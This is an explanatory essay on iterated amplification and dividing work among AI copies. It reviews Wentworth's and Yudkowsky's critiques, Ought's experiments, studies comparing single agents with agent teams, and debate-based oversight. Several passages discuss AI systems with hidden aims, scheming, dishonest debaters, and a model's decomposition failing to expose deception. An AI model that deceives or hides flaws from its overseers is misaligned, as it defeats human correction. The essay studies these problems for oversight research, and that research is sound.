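People often confuse whether dividing work makes a system more capable with whether it lets people oversee work they couldn't judge whole. Dividing work can do one without the other. A hundred subagents might produce an excellent comparison of the clinic's leases that the manager has no way to check. Or the manager might catch a bad comparison by checking it one claim at a time, even though a single model wrote it in one call. Amplification needs both benefits, because the team must be more capable than the model to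 have anything to teach it, and people must be able to tell whether the model learned the right thing.

### Wentworth's case against dividing problems

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published an attack on the idea in which he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He described the attack as deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered opinion. HCH's defenders said that its members, unlike real office workers, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. In his view, organisations work badly because coordinating people and explaining one person's part of a job to another are hard, and copies of one well-meaning person would have the same trouble.

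One of Wentworth's examples is close to the clinic's situation. A business owner who knows no law writes a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. People have had centuries of practice at this and good financial reasons to get it right. Wentworth still expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract.

He accepted that some problems divide well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a scheme that keeps splitting every part needs nearly all of them to divide, and he thought a single part that people couldn't split would ruin it. If aligning AI had 100 parts, each with a 99% chance of being divisible, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them were.

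Wentworth's argument is a little too strong, because an indivisible part is a problem only if it is also too big for one call. In amplification, the model learns to handle larger questions directly as training goes on, so it may become able to handle some indivisible parts. The argument works best against those that are far beyond the model's ability.

An engineer who commented on the post gave an example of such a part. On a team of ten designing a complicated device, everyone had to keep explaining their work to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never have known enough about one another's work to notice such solutions.

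Wentworth also worried that a large tree would select for the most persuasive messages, whether or not they were true. Somebody far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Other people would pass the reply upwards if they found it persuasive, and a bigger tree would produce more replies like this.

### Replies from firms, markets and Ought's defenders

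Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a developer can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to teach each new employee. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was sceptical of HCH, added that economists mostly explain why organisations are inefficient by pointing to conflicts of interest, and asked why copies with shared aims and unlimited free labour would still fail.

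Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Someone else described a shared house in the pandemic, where people who trusted one another spent hours each week negotiating rules. They meant well but didn't know how much an outing mattered to somebody else. They finally agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This simple rule solved most of the problem, and a developer could give a rule like that to every copy of a model.

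Defenders of dividing work also pointed to successful companies. One said that nearly all the Y Combinator start-ups that had sold or gone public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth thought success led to hiring rather than the reverse, and mentioned that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Neither fact is much evidence about amplification, because employees spend months learning how their part fits into the rest, while Ought's participants often had ten minutes or less.

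### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Wentworth mostly doubted that the tree would be capable. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also doubted that it would be safe. He imagined good people following instructions to move symbols around on paper, as in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". Together they might hold a conversation in Chinese that none of them understands. They couldn't use the system to order the food they like, and their good intentions couldn't stop it from planning something terrible, because none of them would understand the plan.

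He asked how people who live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He suspected they could do it only by running a larger program they didn't understand.

Yudkowsky also thought that a perfect imitator of a person would have to be dangerously capable already, and that an imperfect one might not be safe. He did like the reason for using imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since it would have no hidden aims that the person lacks. Whether an imperfect imitation is safe depends on how it differs from the person. One that is exactly like the person but slightly less clever is probably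 fine, but one that merely seems human in conversation could differ in any way that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties. But he said in his replies to Yudkowsky that he had never relied on perfect imitation, and that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is searching for the harmful result. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no such searching, combine them in a way that didn't introduce it, and repeat. He needed informed oversight and reliability to make up for imperfect imitation, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

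Christiano thought much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether thinking can be divided. He suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment. Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

The bank experiment and the other tests by Shen, Zhu and colleagues support Yudkowsky's point about combination, at least for teams where no person divides the work.

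### Why companies chose reinforcement learning

More recently, Dai asked why AI companies improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rather than through amplification. He suggested three possible reasons. Language models might not reason well enough yet, human reasoning might not be good enough for even HCH to work, or perhaps no reasoner can become arbitrarily capable just by repeating the process.

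One reply favoured a version of the last explanation. Reasoning can't replace missing evidence, and looking something up or running a test often takes far less effort than working it out. For example, no number of copies could forecast the weather a year ahead from today's measurements.

Companies may also have started with tasks that have answer keys because the training signal is easier to obtain. That choice doesn't show that amplification fails.

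### People working in relay

In 2018, Ought ran two kinds of experiments on whether groups could solve problems in small pieces. Both are evidence about ability, because the researchers were looking for correct answers rather than ways to supervise anyone. Critics mostly cite the relay, in which a programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle that combined mathematics and programming, then handed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 people worked on 40 problems for a total of 48 hours and solved four.

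The longest chain had 41 people and failed because of one wrong line of code. Nobody found it, because ten minutes was too short to understand a large program and search it for mistakes. Another group got an answer that was wrong only in the eighth decimal place.

Wentworth had heard from a participant that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. The published account is less bleak, since on one problem players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Another participant said progress was best when the notes left a clear next job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the rest.

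The failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because the groups had little time. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans thought one person would need 20 to 90 minutes. So the average group had about as much time as a single programmer would need, and lost some of it to starting again every ten minutes. Ought's 2018 progress report adds that some participants couldn't have solved these problems alone either, and the researchers had no comparison group.

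The other experiments were closer to amplification because people answered separate sub-questions in a tree. Groups of 7 to 10 worked on reading-comprehension questions from a university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per sub-question. Ought estimated that a question one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, which is at least six times as long. Amplification could tolerate some of this extra time because it would be needed only during training, whereas an agent framework needs it on every run.

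Shah says he predicted the relay's poor results and still thought amplification might work. Other defenders said Ought had chosen tasks where success would support a safety argument but failure would not refute one. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable when looking for a promising method, but it makes the idea hard to disprove.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Early tests on language models were more encouraging, though they are now mainly of historical interest. EleutherAI, an open research group, asked GPT-3 to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In one version the model gave the answer directly, and in another it wrote out each step. The researchers also padded the direct version with blank spaces to test whether extra text alone would help by giving the model more computation.

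| Levels of nesting | Step by step | Direct | Direct with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% |

Padding didn't help, so the steps themselves made the difference. But GPT-3 wrote them all in one context, so the test was closer to chain of thought than to a team. In a second test, separate calls split up and recombined functions defined in terms of other functions. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 22.0% at the first level, but was 0.9% by the third.

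On word problems with five possible answers, where guessing would give 20%, the best result was 22.48%. The researchers suspected that the steps of these problems still required large leaps. Writing out steps helped GPT-3 when each step was small enough for it to do. In the arithmetic problems, the brackets already divided the work into steps.

### One agent or several

Current models allow much larger tests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each arrangement the same computing budget. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied enormously.

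On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because its members could study news, company filings and business operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to making the wall. Teams tended to lose their advantage when a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

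*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, one agent did as well as a team or better. The paper's explanation is that passing a message from one agent to another can lose information but can't add any.

Comparing teams with single agents on an equal budget is the right test for a developer deciding how to spend money. It is stricter than necessary for evaluating amplification's safety argument, because Christiano expected teams to use far more computation than one copy. But even without a fixed budget, adding agents doesn't always help. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance rises and then falls as the number of agents increases, while the number of tokens grows with the square of the number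 of agents.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, looked for a rule about when to divide. They treat a task as a network of steps in which some steps depend on others. Where a single link connects two parts of the network, cutting it separates them, and one agent can hand over to another at that point. Reading the clinic's two contracts is like this, since the two jobs meet only at the comparison. Their system, SAIGE, starts a subagent only where it predicts such a link. They compared it with a single agent and three general-purpose methods of dividing work, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

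| Task | Single agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole code project | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday office-style tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

With this model, dividing the programming tasks made the results worse every time, while dividing the other two kinds of task usually improved them. Adding agents or layers of subagents didn't reliably help.

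A person can sometimes find a much better division than these automatic methods. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a task with separate calculations for each investor in a table. An expert's division raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 at about 16% more cost. The same division raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, only from 22.1 to 22.6, so even a good division helps little if the model can't do the parts.

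These studies are evidence against the idea that almost any task benefits from being split. They don't refute Christiano's weaker assumption about a person working with several copies, because hardly any of them had a person directing the splitting.

### What deeper recursion adds

Besides proving that any computable problem can be divided, Yang and colleagues worked out how much the number of layers of calls matters. They compared a model that calls copies of itself with a model that works in one context and replaces old text with summaries. If the number of layers is fixed, the self-calling model can solve only problems that the summarizing model can also solve with a similar context length. If the number of layers is unlimited, a context of length S is enough for the self-calling model to solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S.

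This result matters for agent frameworks, which usually allow only a few layers. In principle, they can do no more than one agent that summarises its notes perfectly. In practice, no agent summarises perfectly, so fresh contexts can still help. Deep recursion has a theoretical advantage, but it may need an exponential number of layers, and it does not make any part of the computation faster.

The researchers trained a small model to decide whether a list of logical conditions could all be true at once. It tried a value for one variable, called itself on what remained, and tried the opposite value if that failed. It solved 64% of problems harder than any it had trained on, where guessing would give 50%. A fairer comparison, using Go on a 4×4 board, tested models of the same size trained on the same examples. The recursive model correctly reproduced 38.5% of searches longer than those in training,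 against 5.6% for a model that erased and summarised its earlier work and 1.0% for one that used ordinary chain of thought.

In both cases the researchers supplied the method for dividing the problems. Ought had found something similar with people in 2018. After a person showed Ought's software how to evaluate two small expressions in a simple programming notation, the software could evaluate every other expression in that notation by itself.

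None of this answers Yudkowsky's objection. The theorem shows that dividing work doesn't limit ability in principle, but to oversee the work, people need parts that are meaningful to them. One of the theorem's proofs splits a computation into the tiny steps of an idealised computer, and a person who carries out one step learns nothing about what the computer is doing.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

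The clearest early test of oversight came from Ought (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. The judges never saw the review, and each judged one step without seeing the others. If they found any step unconvincing, the claim counted as false.

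Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. The settings below are the ones that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (2 of 2) | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

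The method was more accurate than calling every claim false, which would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and with other settings the accuracy for the largest arguments fell to 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance.

Judges accepted a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, but only from remarks scattered through it. In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under one setting, they failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Dividing an argument makes each step easier to check, but somebody who sees only one step has trouble noticing missing evidence.

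### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Researchers working on debate discovered a more basic difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with 99 smaller claims. At least one must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge the mistake. The judge can't take the opponent's word for it, since a dishonest opponent could also claim that a sound argument contains a mistake somewhere.

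*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that many oversight methods that repeatedly split a question are vulnerable to this problem. It proposes having the second debater estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. This works for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. If an argument isn't stable, the method is less useful but no less safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim.

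*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same kind of argument. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). An opponent who checks one of the papers the debater cites, chosen at random, will therefore find a false statement at least a quarter of the time (1/6 ÷ 2/3). But if the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find that error. Under the new rules, a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses.

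The method can save a lot of work. With three layers of arguments like the first one, each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, so 300 attempts would find one about 99% of the time. The full tree would have nearly a million claims at the bottom (99³).

Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better if it can only ask human judges for verdicts. This makes Wentworth's worry about a single bad part more precise. A computer network is secure only if none of its parts has a serious hole, so the argument for its security is fragile. Dividing the argument still works if the opponent can find the hole, because the judge only needs to see that one part, but it fails when the hole is too well hidden for either side to find.

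### Recent tests with people and AI

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether dividing a question helps people correct a model. They took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was unusually low. The model split each question into subtasks and answered them. People answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was lowest, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

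This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. Each figure comes from at most 30 questions. It did not improve accuracy on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers think the model divided those questions by the topic of the conversation, not by whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

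That failure is worrying because spotting deception is a main reason for oversight. It shows the risk of letting a model decide how people will check its work, as agent frameworks usually do. It isn't quite a failure of amplification, because in amplification a person would have chosen the subtasks and could have asked about deception directly.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the wider evidence on AI-assisted oversight as mixed. In one study, a model called CriticGPT improved the work of individual people, but people working with the model did no better than the model alone.

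Another approach divides the judging among specialists instead of dividing the task. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists only say which answers are wrong in their own field, without needing to know the right one. The researchers use these judgments to estimate how often a model is right and to improve it. This works better for questions with a fixed list of answers, such as a diagnosis, than for open-ended plans.

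Amplification's hardest intended use was overseeing research on AI safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current methods of oversight assume one person can judge each subtask correctly. One subtask might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether its successor is scheming. Experts could disagree about that even if they had all the evidence. Dividing the work would still help if the parts were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows whether that is true for this kind of research.
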